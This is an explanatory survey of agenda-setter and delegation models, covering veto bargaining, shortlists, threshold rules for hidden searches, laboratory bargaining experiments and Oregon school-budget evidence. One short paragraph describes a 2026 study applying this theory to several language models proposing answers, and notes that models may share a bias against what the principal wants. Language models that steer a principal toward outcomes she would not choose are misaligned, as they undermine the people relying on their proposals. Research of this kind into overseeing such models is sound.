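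She may therefore do better by keeping her preferences to herself. Kartik and his co-authors apply their model to a salesperson who decides which products to show. If all customers reveal exactly what they want, none of them is better off than if nobody had revealed anything, and some are usually worse off. But revealing a little can sometimes help. If most customers want the top product, the salesperson may show everyone only that. Customers with modest tastes who identify themselves as a group can get him to show them a range of cheaper products.

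### When the principal lacks information

So far, the principal has known her own ideal point. In *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining*, Kim, Kim and Van Weelden (2023) assume that neither player knows it, but that the setter can commission a study and must report the result honestly. Suppose the default is 0 and the principal's loss is the square of the outcome's distance from her ideal, so she minds large misses disproportionately. She then accepts any proposal up to twice her expected ideal. Suppose also that the setter's ideal is 100 and hers is equally likely to be anywhere from −60 to 100, where a negative ideal means she wants less than the default. Her expected ideal is 20, so without a study he gets 40. If his losses are also squared, his best study reveals only whether her ideal is above −33. Five times out of six, the study finds that it is, which raises her expected ideal to 33, and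 she accepts 67. Otherwise the default stays. The average outcome rises from 40 to about 56, but on average she is no better off than if she had refused every proposal. Persuasion adds most to the setter's power when he and the principal are likely to disagree. If her ideal is certain to be above the default, he does best to reveal nothing.

The principal may also be unsure what the setter wants, or what his proposal contains. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, models voters who know the default but have no time to study the alternative. Their votes cannot depend on its content, so the setter has no reason to compromise and proposes the policy he most prefers.

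In the baseline example, the setter would then propose 100 instead of 80. Suppose the principal thinks his ideal is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. She expects the proposal to be 25 away from her ideal of 50 on average, whereas the default is 30 away, so she approves. The outcome is 100, which is worse for her than the default. If the default had been 30 instead of 20, she would have refused. Her ignorance therefore leads the setter to propose something more extreme, but it can also prevent an agreement. Even if she knows his ideal is 100, he gains nothing by moderating a proposal that she cannot read. She assumes it is 100 and refuses, although she would have accepted 80 if she could see it.

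If proposing is expensive, the chooser can learn something from the fact that the setter made a proposal at all. In California, according to figures that Lupia cites, successful sponsors of ballot initiatives spent an average of $755,000 just to qualify for the November 1988 ballot. Suppose that proposing costs the setter as much as moving the outcome by 70 units is worth to him. With a default of 20, only a setter whose ideal is at least 90 could recover that cost. Any proposal the chooser sees must then be at least 40 away from her ideal, while the default is only 30 away, so she refuses without reading it. The setter foresees this and makes no proposal.

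Lupia also considers an endorser whom everyone trusts but who reveals only whether the proposal is above or below the default of 20. This protects the principal from a setter who wants less than 20, since she can safely refuse anything below the default, but not from one who wants 100. If she learns only that the proposal is above 20, she expects it to miss her ideal by about 21 instead of 25, so she is more willing to approve it. Endorsements make voters better informed on the whole, but one that reveals only the direction of a change can help a setter who wants to go much too far.

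Lupia tested the effect of costly proposals in the laboratory. When proposing was free, 67% of votes matched what a fully informed voter should have chosen, compared with 73% when it was costly and 95% when voters had full information. The share of elections that ended with the alternative the median voter should have preferred rose more, from 55% with free proposals to 86% with costly ones. Part of that rise is automatic, because Lupia counts the default as the right outcome whenever the setter proposes nothing. Judging by the number of votes cast, this probably happened in about 30 of the 80 elections with costly proposals.

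### Amendments and rival proposals

With a right to amend, the principal changes the baseline proposal of 80 to 50. The setter still makes a proposal, because he prefers 50 to the default of 20, but his power falls to zero.

In practice, amending a plan takes time and knowledge. Suppose the principal finds rewriting the proposal as bad as an outcome 12 units from her ideal. She will then accept anything within 12 units of her ideal, so the setter proposes 62 and she doesn't amend it. If she finds rewriting as bad as an outcome 30 or more units away, she never does it, and he gets 80 as before. The setter can therefore move the outcome as far from her ideal as she will tolerate to avoid rewriting, up to the limit that her veto already sets. If he can make his drafts harder to rewrite, he can regain much of the power he lost when she gained the right to amend.

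Criminal law in the United States contains a limited right of this kind. Under the doctrine of lesser-included offences, a jury may convict a defendant of a less serious crime that the charge implies, such as manslaughter when the charge is murder. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* treats the prosecutor as the setter, the jury as the principal and an acquittal as the default. Without the doctrine, a prosecutor who wanted the heaviest penalty could charge only murder, so that jurors who favoured manslaughter could not convict the defendant of it and would have to choose between murder and acquittal. The doctrine does not hurt the prosecutor, however, if he is so unsure of the jury's preferences that he would have offered the lesser charges anyway.

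A rival setter can protect the principal even if the principal cannot amend proposals, but the effect depends on what the rival wants. Suppose both setters submit proposals, the principal picks the one she likes best, and each setter cares only about the outcome.

If the rival's ideal is 30, the outcome is 50. The rival can beat a proposal of 80 with 30, which is closer to her ideal. If the first setter comes down to 65, the rival can still win by going up to 36. Each can keep beating the other until both propose 50. The outcome would also be 50 if the rival's ideal were 10, because he would still rather move towards her ideal than let the first setter win.

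If the rival's ideal is 70, the outcome is 70. The rival proposes 70, and the first setter could beat that only with a proposal closer to 50, which the first setter would like even less. If the rival's ideal is 90, the outcome stays at 80, because both setters want as much as she will accept.

If the rival could answer with a proposal of his own, the first setter has a reason to start at 50, so the rival may not need to write one. The threat is weaker if drafting is expensive. If a rival at 30 would pay for a counter-proposal only when it moved the outcome more than 10 units toward him, the first setter can safely propose 55.

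A rival helps the principal less if it can submit only one plan and cannot revise it. If that plan is 35, it works like a better default. The principal now refuses anything above 65, so the first setter proposes 65. Kartik and his co-authors mention a similar case, in which an organization can reject a search committee's candidates and still appoint one of two people it already employs.

Several drafters with the same aims may therefore be no better for the principal than one. If three departments all want the largest programme she will approve, and none cares whose plan she picks, they can all propose 80. Three contractors might also like a large job, but each wants the job for itself. One can win it by offering 79, another can then win it by offering 78, and so on until someone offers her 50.

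## Shortlists and searches the principal cannot see

A setter may be the only person who knows which options exist, because he either drew up the shortlist or did the searching. The principal then chooses only from the options he shows her.

Many institutions try to limit this power by making the setter submit several options. *On the rule of k names* (Barberà and Coelho, 2004) studies procedures in which one side lists k candidates for an office and the other appoints one of them. The practice goes back at least to the sixth century, when the clergy and leading citizens in parts of Eastern Europe chose three names and the archbishop picked a bishop from among them. When Barberà and Coelho wrote, Brazil's president chose the rectors of federal universities from lists of three, and Mexico's president gave the Senate three names for a seat on the Supreme Court.

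### Padding a list

Suppose the team head has ten possible plans, for 3 to 12 hires, and must show the manager exactly three, from which she has to pick one. Her ideal is still six hires, and he wants twelve. He can't get twelve, because she would prefer any other plan on the list. But if he lists the plans for 10, 11 and 12 hires, she picks ten. He includes the other two only because she likes them even less.

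The same trick works for any pool of n options and any list of k, as long as the setter knows how the principal ranks the options. He can secure any option except her bottom k − 1. To secure one, he fills the rest of the list with options she ranks lower, and each of the bottom k − 1 has too few below it for this to work. He can therefore secure n − k + 1 options. With ten plans and a list of three, he can secure any of her top eight, including the plan for ten hires, which she ranks eighth.

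Each plan added to the list therefore protects her only a little more. To be sure of getting one of her three favourite plans, she would have to demand a list of eight. If the pool grows to 100 plans and the list stays at three, he can secure any one of 98 plans.

Who picks the names matters much more. A list of three drawn at random from the ten plans would include at least one of her three favourites 71% of the time. Barberà and Coelho mention a US civil service rule that comes closer to this. Examiners score the applicants for a job, and the manager hires one of the top three available, so the scores determine who is on the list.

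Padding can even consist of options that nobody wants. In one of Barberà and Coelho's examples, the setter ranks four candidates a, b, c, d, and the principal ranks them c, b, a, d. The outcome depends on the length of the list as follows:

| Names required | Setter's best list | Principal picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | a |
| 2 | a, d | a |
| 3 | a, b, d | b |
| 4 | a, b, c, d | c |

With a list of two, the setter gets his favourite, a, by pairing him with d, whom both sides like least. If d withdrew, the setter would have to pair a with b or c, both of whom the principal prefers to a, so the best he could get is b. In general, removing a candidate whom everyone likes least has much the same effect as adding a name to the list. A setter who can invent hopeless options is a greater worry for the principal, because he can cancel out any increase in the list's length. If the team head may also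 draft plans for 20 and 30 hires, he can list them beside the plan for twelve, and the manager will pick twelve.

Barberà and Coelho also show that a list of k names gives the principal the same outcome as letting her strike out k − 1 options before the setter chooses among the rest. A list of three is therefore equivalent to two vetoes, and she would waste both on plans for 20 and 30 hires.

When the two sides have exactly opposite preferences, they both want the same role. With ten options and a list of three, whoever writes the list gets his third choice, and whoever picks from it gets her eighth. With a list of eight, he gets his eighth choice and she gets her third. *On the advantages and disadvantages of being the first mover* (Barberà and Coelho, 2018) examines when two parties could agree in advance on who lists and who picks, and finds that they may be unable to.

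A principal who will deal with the setter again can also defend herself with a threat. In the example with four candidates, she could say that she will appoint d if the setter lists only a and d. If he believes her, he lists a and b instead, and she gets b. Carrying out the threat would give her the worst candidate, so it is credible only if she cares about future lists.

The principal may also benefit from the way a committee compiles its list. Suppose three people draw up a list of three names, and two of them want candidate a. If the majority controls the whole list, it can fill the other two places with candidates the principal likes less than a. But if each member votes for one candidate and the three with the most votes go on the list, as in the Brazilian rector elections, the third member can vote for the principal's favourite. At most three candidates can receive votes, so the favourite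 is sure to make the list and get the job, which helps the principal more than an extra name or two would have.

### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. In their model, a manager and a subordinate each try to find out what the available projects are worth. If the manager succeeds, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, he recommends his own favourite. She approves it because their interests overlap enough to make it better for her than doing nothing, and picking a project blindly could be disastrous.

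Suppose the principal's search succeeds 40% of the time and the agent's succeeds 80% of the time. The agent then has real authority over 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of decisions, although the principal has formal authority over all of them. If the principal takes on more teams and has less time for each, the agent's share rises without any change in the rules.

The principal can also announce in advance which kinds of project she will accept. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (2010), by Mark Armstrong and John Vickers, the setter finds a number of projects and shows the principal only the one he proposes. She can benefit from ruling out projects that are only slightly better for her than nothing, because he may then propose a much better one that he would otherwise have kept to himself.

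The goal of this kind of research is to find the principal's best rule, which is often complicated. In *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018) use nearly the same model but ask how much the principal loses by letting someone else search, and whether a simple rule can limit the loss.

### A threshold for hidden searches

In their model, the setter examines n candidates, each an independent random draw from the same distribution. Every candidate has one value for the principal and another for him. He proposes one, and she never sees the other n − 1. If she refuses it, both get zero. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove that she can always set a minimum quality, or *threshold*, that gives her, on average, at least half of what she would get by examining all n candidates herself and taking the best. This holds whatever the setter wants, as long as he prefers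 an accepted proposal to none.

The following example, which is not from their paper, shows how much a threshold can matter. Suppose the setter examines ten plans whose values to the principal are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the principal searched for herself, the best plan would be worth 10/11 ≈ 0.91 to her on average. Now suppose the setter's aims are exactly opposed to hers, so that a plan worth x to her is worth 1 − x to the setter. If she accepts every proposal, the setter proposes the worst of the ten plans, and she gets 1/11 ≈ 0.09 on average.

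Now suppose that she accepts only plans worth at least t. All ten plans fall short with a probability of t¹⁰. Otherwise he proposes one that passes, so her average payoff is at least

t × (1 − t¹⁰).

This is highest when t is about 0.79, at a little over 0.71. She does better than that, because even the worst plan that passes is usually somewhat above the threshold. Her exact average against an opposed setter is t + 1/11 − t¹⁰ − t¹¹/11, or 0.78 at that t.

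| Setter's aims | No threshold | Threshold of 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the principal's | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated to the principal's | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Exactly opposed | 0.09 | 0.78 |

With the threshold, the setter's aims hardly matter to the principal. This protection has a drawback if he shares her aims, because she then refuses his best plan on the rare occasions when it falls below the threshold.

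A shortlist helps her much less. If the opposed setter had to show her three of the ten plans, he would show the three worst, and the best of those is worth 3/11 ≈ 0.27 on average. She would have to see nine of the ten plans to do as well as she does with one proposal and a threshold. Kleinberg and Kleinberg prove more generally that no procedure does better for her than a single proposal with a well-chosen rule for accepting it. She could note every outcome a procedure might lead to and announce that she will accept exactly those. The setter would then propose the outcome he would have steered the procedure to anyway. In their model, only the plan she adopts has to be real, so he could pad a list with invented plans.

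### Why half is always possible

The general proof uses a different threshold, t, which the best of the n candidates has an even chance of reaching. Let S be the average total amount by which candidates exceed t, counting zero for those that fall short. The best candidate is worth at most t plus that total, so the principal's own search gives her at most t + S on average.

When the setter runs the search, at least one candidate passes half the time, and the principal then gets at least t, which contributes t/2 to her average. When only one candidate passes, the setter has nothing else to propose, so she also gets that candidate's full excess over t. For each candidate, the chance that none of the others passes is at least one half and does not depend on that candidate's own value, so these excesses add at least S/2 to her average. Her average is therefore at least (t + S)/2, half of the most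 that her own search could give her.

In the uniform example, this threshold is 0.93 and gives her only 0.48 against an opposed setter. The lower threshold of 0.79 is better there because good plans are common. The proof's threshold is safe for any distribution, including those where nearly all the value lies in rare plans.

For such distributions, half is also the most she can be sure of. Suppose ordinary plans are worth 1 to her, and there is a 1% chance that a large search also turns up a plan worth 100. Her own search would average 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99. The setter prefers ordinary plans, so if she accepts them, he always proposes one and she gets 1. If she holds out for the rare plan, she gets 100 once in a hundred searches, which also averages 1.

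Kleinberg and Kleinberg found their result through a problem in probability theory. A gambler sees random prizes one at a time and must take each one immediately or lose it, while a prophet who knows them all in advance takes the best. A *prophet inequality* is a guarantee that the gambler can win, on average, at least a certain share of the prophet's average winnings. For example, she can secure half by taking the first prize that reaches a suitable threshold.

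The setter's candidates, ranked from his favorite down, correspond to the gambler's prizes in order of arrival. He proposes the first candidate that reaches the principal's threshold, just as the gambler takes the first prize that reaches hers. If he has found plans worth 0.60, 0.85 and 0.95 to the principal, likes them in that order and faces a threshold of 0.79, he proposes the one worth 0.85. The gambler can secure half whatever order the prizes arrive in, so the principal can secure half however the setter ranks his candidates.

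The principal can do better if the agent's tastes are unrelated to hers. Setting a minimum quality for proposals then gets her about 63% of the value she would get by searching herself. If she can also see how much the agent gains from a proposal, she can demand higher quality the more he gains, which gets her close to 74.5% when there are many candidates.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg also consider a version in which everyone knows what each option would be worth, but someone must pay to find out whether it is feasible. The principal should subtract from each option's value the cost of investigating it divided by the chance that it is feasible, and compare the result with her threshold. An option worth 10 that costs 1 to investigate and has a one-in-four chance of being feasible counts as 10 − 4 = 6. The principal again gets at least half of what she would get, after costs, by searching herself.

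### What the threshold depends on

A threshold works like a better default, but only if the setter believes the principal will stick to it. If she refuses a plan worth 0.70, she is left with nothing, and a setter who expects her to give in will ignore the threshold. Her average against an opposed setter then falls back to 0.09, as in the basic setter model. *Delegated Online Search* (2022) makes the related point that a principal who commits to a rule can do much better than in any equilibrium where each side simply responds to the other.

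She must also know roughly how many candidates he examined. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that this matters more than knowing how much he gains from his proposal. The uniform example shows what happens when she sets her threshold for ten plans and the true number is different:

| Plans examined | Her own search | Opposed setter, threshold 0.79 | Opposed setter, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
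| 3 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

If he examines only three plans, about half of his searches produce nothing she will accept. If he examines 100, he can almost always find one that barely passes, so he keeps nearly all the benefit of the extra searching. If she knew he had examined 100, she could raise the threshold to about 0.95.

The threshold is useless if she cannot tell what a proposal is worth, since an opposed setter will propose the worst plan and call it excellent. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who can pay to inspect any option and learn its true worth, whether or not the setter proposed it. If only one option in a very large pool is any good, she could pay for many inspections before finding it, whereas the setter can point to it at once. If inspections are very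 expensive, she does better to pick an option without inspecting any.

Because of such cases, neither searching on her own nor inspecting only his proposals guarantees her a fixed share of what the best procedure would achieve. But if consulting him is free, the better of the two in each case gives her at least a third. This guarantee is weaker than Kleinberg and Kleinberg's, because it is measured against a procedure that also has inspection costs. In the uniform example, if she could pick a plan without inspecting it, she would get 0.50 on average. Inspecting every proposal from an opposed setter beats that only if each inspection costs less than about 0.31.

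The setter also has to want a deal. The opposed setter in the example wants the plan that is worst for her, but he prefers any plan to none. If he preferred the default, he could act as a gatekeeper by falsely reporting that no plan met her standard. She would find it hard to catch him, since even an honest search of ten plans falls short of 0.79 about 9% of the time.

Finally, he must be able to go back to every candidate he has examined. *Delegated Online Search* gives the example of a headhunter whose candidates may take other jobs while the search continues. He has to decide whether to propose each one before seeing the next, so he may let an acceptable candidate go, hoping to find one he likes better, and end up with nobody. The principal is then no longer guaranteed a fixed share of her best candidate's value.

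### Proposals with several parts

Many proposals are packages, such as a set of projects for next year's budget. A threshold for each item is not enough to protect the principal, because mediocre items can crowd out valuable ones. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which she can adopt any two of three projects. Two of the three are safe and worth 1 each to her. The third is worth 12 with probability one quarter and nothing otherwise. The setter gains something from each project but prefers the safe ones, so he proposes both and she gets 2.

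She does better if she announces that she will accept at most one safe project and will accept the risky one only when it is worth 12. The setter then proposes one safe project and adds the risky one whenever it qualifies. Her average rises to 1 + 12/4 = 4, compared with 4.75 if she could see everything and choose for herself.

Rules of this kind, which reserve places for different sorts of item, guarantee her at least half the value she would get by choosing for herself when the limits on a package have a regular structure called a *matroid*, such as a cap on the total number of items. With less regular limits, such as a budget that items of different sizes use up, she cannot always secure half, but *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) shows that she can secure about 41%. In both papers, she needs to check only the items he proposes, but the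 guarantees require that he gain from every item she accepts. Otherwise he could leave out a valuable one without losing anything.

### Several people searching

Competition among setters can replace the threshold. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) models several setters who each search separately and make one proposal, and the principal takes the best. A setter gains only if she picks his proposal, like the contractors in the previous section who each wanted the job.

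If the setters can see what the others have found, the principal gets a plan at least as good for her as the best one found by the second-best setter. Suppose one setter has plans worth 0.6 and 0.9 to her and prefers the first, while his rival's best plan is worth 0.7. If he proposes 0.6, the rival can win with 0.7, so he has to propose 0.9. In the uniform example, dividing the ten plans between two such setters gives her at least 0.76 on average, and dividing them among five gives her at least 0.81. One opposed setter with the best threshold gives her 0.78. With competing setters, she doesn't need to know how many plans they examined or how good plans usually are.

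This protection can disappear if the setters know only their own candidates. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct cases in which what is good for the principal is bad for the setter who proposes it. A setter gains so little from winning with a candidate she likes that he prefers to gamble on his own favorite, even though it will probably lose. If every setter does this, they all propose the candidates that are worst for her. With two setters and five uniformly distributed plans each, she would get only about 0.24. Competition also helps her little if one setter has much better candidates than the others, because they put no pressure on him.

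The principal's prospects are better when the setters' tastes are unrelated to hers. *ALIGN* (2026) applies this theory to several language models that each propose answers to a problem. Under that assumption, it derives a minimum probability that every answer the models have reason to choose is one the principal would prefer. The minimum is about 14% for two models and approaches 61% as the number of models grows. The assumption excludes models that share a bias against what the principal wants, and adding more of those may not help her.

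## Laboratory experiments with human setters

An experimenter can let one participant make proposals, let the others only accept or refuse them, and see how much the proposer takes. Researchers control the rules and payoffs, and they usually remove any context that might give participants other reasons to care about the outcome, as Palfrey (2014) explains in *Experiments in Political Economy*. Human setters in these experiments gain from controlling the proposals, but usually less than the setter model predicts.

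### Dividing a sum of money

In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum, say $10, and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. The first player is the setter and the second is the principal, whose default is zero and whose ideal is the whole $10. Because any amount is better for her than nothing, the model predicts that the setter will keep practically everything and that she will accept.

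*Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) pooled 75 results from 37 papers. On average, setters offered 40% of the money, and principals refused 16% of the offers. If $10 is at stake, the average offer leaves the principal $6 short of her ideal, whereas the model predicts a shortfall of almost $10. The refusals are even harder to reconcile with the model, which predicts that nobody refuses. A principal who turns down $2 gives up that money to stop the setter from getting $8.

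A setter who expects such refusals may offer a lot without caring about fairness. Suppose the setter is dividing $10, and principals accept $4 in 95% of cases but $2 in only half. Offering $4 then earns the setter $5.70 on average, and offering $2 earns him $4. To test whether fairness also matters, researchers use the *dictator game*, in which the recipient cannot refuse. A setter who feared only refusal would give nothing there. In the meta-analysis *Dictator Games*, Engel (2011) found that people gave away about 28% on average. Setters therefore seem to be motivated by both fairness and fear of refusal, and the right to refuse adds roughly 12 percentage points to what the other player is offered. This estimate is rough because it compares different sets of experiments, and some dictators may be generous because they know that a researcher will see what they do.

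Oosterbeek and his co-authors found lower refusal rates when more money was at stake. Andersen and colleagues (2011), in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, ran the game in India with much larger sums than earlier experimenters had used. Principals became less likely to refuse the same percentage of a larger sum, and at the highest stakes the refusal rate approached zero. A manager who would lose a year's hiring by rejecting a greedy plan is closer to the principals in those high-stakes games than to those in a $10 game, so her sense of fairness may protect her less than it would on a small matter.

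### Gains that the principal cannot see

The principal has to know what the setter gets from an offer to find it unfair. Kagel, Kim and Moser (1996), in *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs*, had players divide 100 chips that could be worth 30 cents each to one player and 10 cents each to the other. If the setter has the more valuable chips, an equal division of the money gives the principal 75 chips and each player $7.50. An even split of the chips looks fair but pays the setter $15 and the principal $5. When only the setter knew that his chips were worth more, he typically offered close to half of them, and principals seldom refused.

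Voting experiments hide the setter's gain in another way. *The effect of information on voting behavior and electoral outcomes* (Lupia, 1994) describes the design behind Lupia's results on costly proposals. Undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology took part in four experiments of 40 elections each. Outcomes were points from 0 to 999, and one participant, the setter, could propose an alternative to a default that everyone knew. Temporary walls stopped participants from communicating. In a quarter of the elections, proposing was free and voters saw exactly what the setter proposed, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. But the voters did not know the setter's ideal point, so they could not tell how much he stood to gain.

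In these elections, 95% of votes went to the option that paid the voter more, so at most one vote in twenty can have been a protest against a proposal that would have left the voter better off. Protesting would have cost voters little. At the exchange rate Lupia used, moving the outcome by 100 points was worth about eight cents to the setter. The result fits the view that people stop refusing unfair offers when they cannot see the unfairness, but voters may have had other reasons not to protest. A single vote in a majority election often changes nothing, and a point on a line doesn't look much like a share of someone's money.

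This matters outside the laboratory because a principal rarely knows what a proposal is worth to the person who wrote it. The manager knows what ten hires would cost her, but she mostly has to guess how they would affect the team head's standing or workload.

### Committees with a single proposer

Committee experiments are closer to the manager's situation, because the participants can talk and refusing a proposal doesn't necessarily end the process. Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, studied five-person committees of MBA students at the University of Chicago. Each committee had to choose a point on a plane, and each member wanted that point to be as close as possible to his or her own ideal. The experimenters arranged the ideals so that member 2's would beat any other point in a majority vote, which makes it the benchmark here, as the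 median voter's ideal is on a line.

Under the *open rule*, any member could propose amendments. Under the *closed rule*, only one member, the "convener", could make proposals, and a majority had to approve them. If the committee agreed on nothing, the outcome was a point so far away that every member would have preferred any of the five ideals to it. The setter model therefore predicts that a convener will get exactly what he or she wants. The published outcomes allow a comparison:

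| Who could propose | Committees | Distance from benchmark to convener's ideal | Average movement towards convener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 7 | – | – |
| Member 3 only | 5 | 47 | 6 (12%) |
| Member 4 only | 8 | 131 | 46 (35%) |

With open amendments, the committees ended up about 2 units from the benchmark on average. Making member 4 the convener, with the sole right to propose, clearly changed the outcome, but moved it only about a third of the way to that member's ideal. One of member 4's eight committees chose the benchmark itself, while another went more than 60% of the way to the convener's ideal. Member 3 gained even less as convener, partly because one committee adopted a point without the convener's vote. Kormendi and Plott suspected that its members had misunderstood the convener's powers or that the convener had given them up.

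They interpret their results as support for a different theory, based on the *core*. An outcome is in the core if no group with the power to replace it would want to. Under the closed rule, any such group must include the convener, so the core is the straight line from the benchmark to the convener's ideal. With member 4 as convener, the outcomes were on average about 5 units from that line. But the convener has no power at one end of the line and all of it at the other, so the theory correctly predicts the direction in which a setter will pull a committee but not how far.

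In an earlier experiment, reported in *Cooperative Game Models of the Influence of the Closed Rule*, Isaac and Plott (1978) had three-person committees choose among ten options. The core predicted the committees' choices well, but some people thought the predicted outcome was also the fair one, so the experiment could not show whether the core or fairness explained the votes.

In the Chicago experiment, members had little basis for comparing their gains because they scored points in very different units and were not allowed to mention amounts. Each member's score was ranked against those of students in the same seat on other committees. The top fifth earned two extra points towards a course grade, and the next fifth earned one. A member who did badly therefore had no reason to envy the convener's score. However, if the convener had revealed his or her ideal, anyone could see whether a proposal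 was lopsided.

A better explanation is probably that the members lost so little by refusing. In the setter model, a refusal brings the default, but in these committees the convener could replace a rejected proposal as often as necessary, and the default applied only if the members never agreed. The members could therefore turn down a proposal at the convener's ideal and wait for a better one. The convener also stood to lose as much as they did if the talks failed.

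Eavey and Miller (1983) tested Niskanen's theory directly in *Bureaucratic Agenda Control*. In their experiments, a monopoly on proposals let the setter bargain with the voters but not impose his or her favourite outcome on them. This supports Miller and Moe's complaint that Niskanen had made the legislature too passive. The outcome can still differ from the median voter's ideal, however, because a setter with a monopoly can shift it by bargaining.

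Eavey (1987), in *Bureaucratic Competition and Agenda Control*, had bureaus compete to make proposals to three-person committees. The results suggest that simply duplicating a bureau's functions is not enough to remove the setter's advantage, which is what theory predicts when the rivals want similar things. When Eavey and Miller (1995), in *Subcommittee Agenda Control*, instead gave each setter control of proposals on a separate issue, the setters made deals with one another. A principal who splits the drafting between two departments may therefore receive two proposals that reflect a deal between the departments.

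### Buying a majority

When a committee divides money, the setter needs to satisfy only enough members to pass the proposal, so the others compete to be included in it. Suppose three people must divide $30 by majority vote. A random draw picks one of them to propose a division. If the proposal fails, a second draw picks someone to make a final one, and if that fails too, nobody gets anything.

In the second round, the setter can keep the whole $30, because the others would get nothing by refusing and the model assumes that they accept when indifferent. Before the second draw, each member has a one-in-three chance of being that setter, so each expects $10. The first setter therefore needs to offer $10 to only one of the others. The model predicts that the first setter will keep $20, compared with $10 under an equal split, and that the third member will get nothing. This is a small version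 of a well-known model of legislatures by David Baron and John Ferejohn.

Fréchette, Kagel and Lehrer (2003), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested the theory under closed and open rules. Setters got more than their coalition partners under both, but they shared the money within the coalition much more equally than the theory predicts. Under the closed rule, participants learned to leave out members whose votes they did not need. The open rule, under which another member could amend the proposal, reduced the setter's advantage and spread the money more evenly, but it also delayed agreement. Baranski and Morton (2022) pooled data from experiments on Baron and Ferejohn's model and likewise found that setters earned more than their partners but less than the theory predicts.

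Conversation can remove much of that restraint. In *Communication in Multilateral Bargaining* (2014), Marina Agranov and Chloe Tergiman let participants exchange messages before the setter made a proposal, and setters took considerably more, close to what the theory predicts. A member who fears being left out has a reason to tell the setter privately how little he would accept, and another member can then offer to accept less. In the $30 example, a setter who would have offered $15 to be safe may learn that $10 is enough.

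Talking therefore works differently here than it could in the Chicago committees, where the members who wanted points near the benchmark had similar interests and could refuse together. Here members compete for shares of a fixed sum, so anyone who holds out risks losing his share to someone more accommodating.

### The flying club

Most of these participants knew exactly what each outcome would pay them, risked little, and had no lasting relationship with the setter. A real manager may be unsure what she wants and will see the team head again next year. She can then punish him for an excessive plan, but he can also remember what she accepted. The experiments do not show which effect is stronger.

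Michael Levine and Charles Plott influenced a real decision and then ran laboratory experiments to check what had happened. They belonged to a large flying club that was about to choose a new fleet of aircraft by majority vote at one meeting. Earlier discussions had narrowed the possibilities to a few hundred, and the members disagreed strongly. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine 1978) recounts that the two men had their own preferences about the fleet and an opportunity to shape the agenda. They designed a sequence of votes to produce the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it.

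Their method did not depend on a default or on hiding any option. Members voted between groups of fleets, and each vote eliminated the losing group. An invented example with five members and four fleets shows how much the first question can matter:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members 1 and 2 | four basic | six fast | four fast | six basic |
| Member 3 | four fast | six fast | six basic | four basic |
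| Member 4 | six basic | six fast | four fast | four basic |
| Member 5 | six fast | four fast | six basic | four basic |

Suppose each member votes for the group that contains his or her favourite. If the club first decides how many planes to buy, four beats six by three votes to two, and the members then choose four fast planes over four basic ones. If it first decides on the type, basic beats fast by three votes to two, and the club ends up with six basic planes. Six fast planes lose under both agendas, even though a majority would prefer them to any other fleet. The board of three had no such favourite, because its preferences ran in a circle.

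If the members look ahead and realize that voting for four planes leads to four fast ones and voting for six leads to six fast ones, they will vote for six by four to one. They would also reach six fast planes if the first question were about the type. The power the setter gains from choosing the order therefore depends on members answering each question without looking ahead.

A single meeting cannot show that the agenda affected the decision, because nobody knows what the club would have chosen under a different agenda. Plott and Levine therefore ran experiments with the same kind of voting procedure. In their theory, a member facing two groups of options might pick the one with her favourite, avoid the one with her least favourite, or compare the averages, and her choice among these rules is partly random. The experiments indicated that the club's decision could not be dismissed as an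 accident. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* claims only that control of the agenda is enough to control the decision "within a range of circumstances", whose boundaries were not yet known.

Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) designed a new setting that encouraged discussion and interaction, and found that the agenda was still a predominant factor in the group's choice. Discussion might have limited the agenda's influence, since members who talk could notice where the votes are leading.

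The order mattered much less in Casella's (2011) experiments, where committee members voted on a series of separate issues and could save votes from one to use on another. Letting the chair decide the order of the issues made no difference to what participants earned. Members could respond by moving their votes to the issues they cared about most. Every issue also still came to a vote, whereas at the flying club a fleet that lost in an early round was eliminated.

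## Evidence from referendums and legislatures

Romer and Rosenthal tested the setter model on Oregon's school budgets. By 1971, each district's *tax base*, the amount of property tax it could levy without a vote, had grown to about 25 times its 1916 level, but a base of zero stayed at zero. Education Week (1989) reported that 100 of the state's 303 districts still had no base and had to ask their voters for money every year. Two districts with similar families and house values could therefore face very different defaults because one had spent more on its schools in 1916.

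The 1916 figures were not random. Voters in places that spent generously then may have continued to value education, in which case a high base would go with high spending for reasons unrelated to the school board. But this would tend to make setter power harder to detect, since the setter model predicts higher spending where the default is low.

### The threat of closed schools

In papers from 1982, which Ladha and colleagues summarize, Romer and Rosenthal found that the default helped explain what districts spent. An equation that included the default fitted the data significantly better than the standard equation based on the median voter's demand. The setter's advantage was greatest where the default was too low to keep the schools open.

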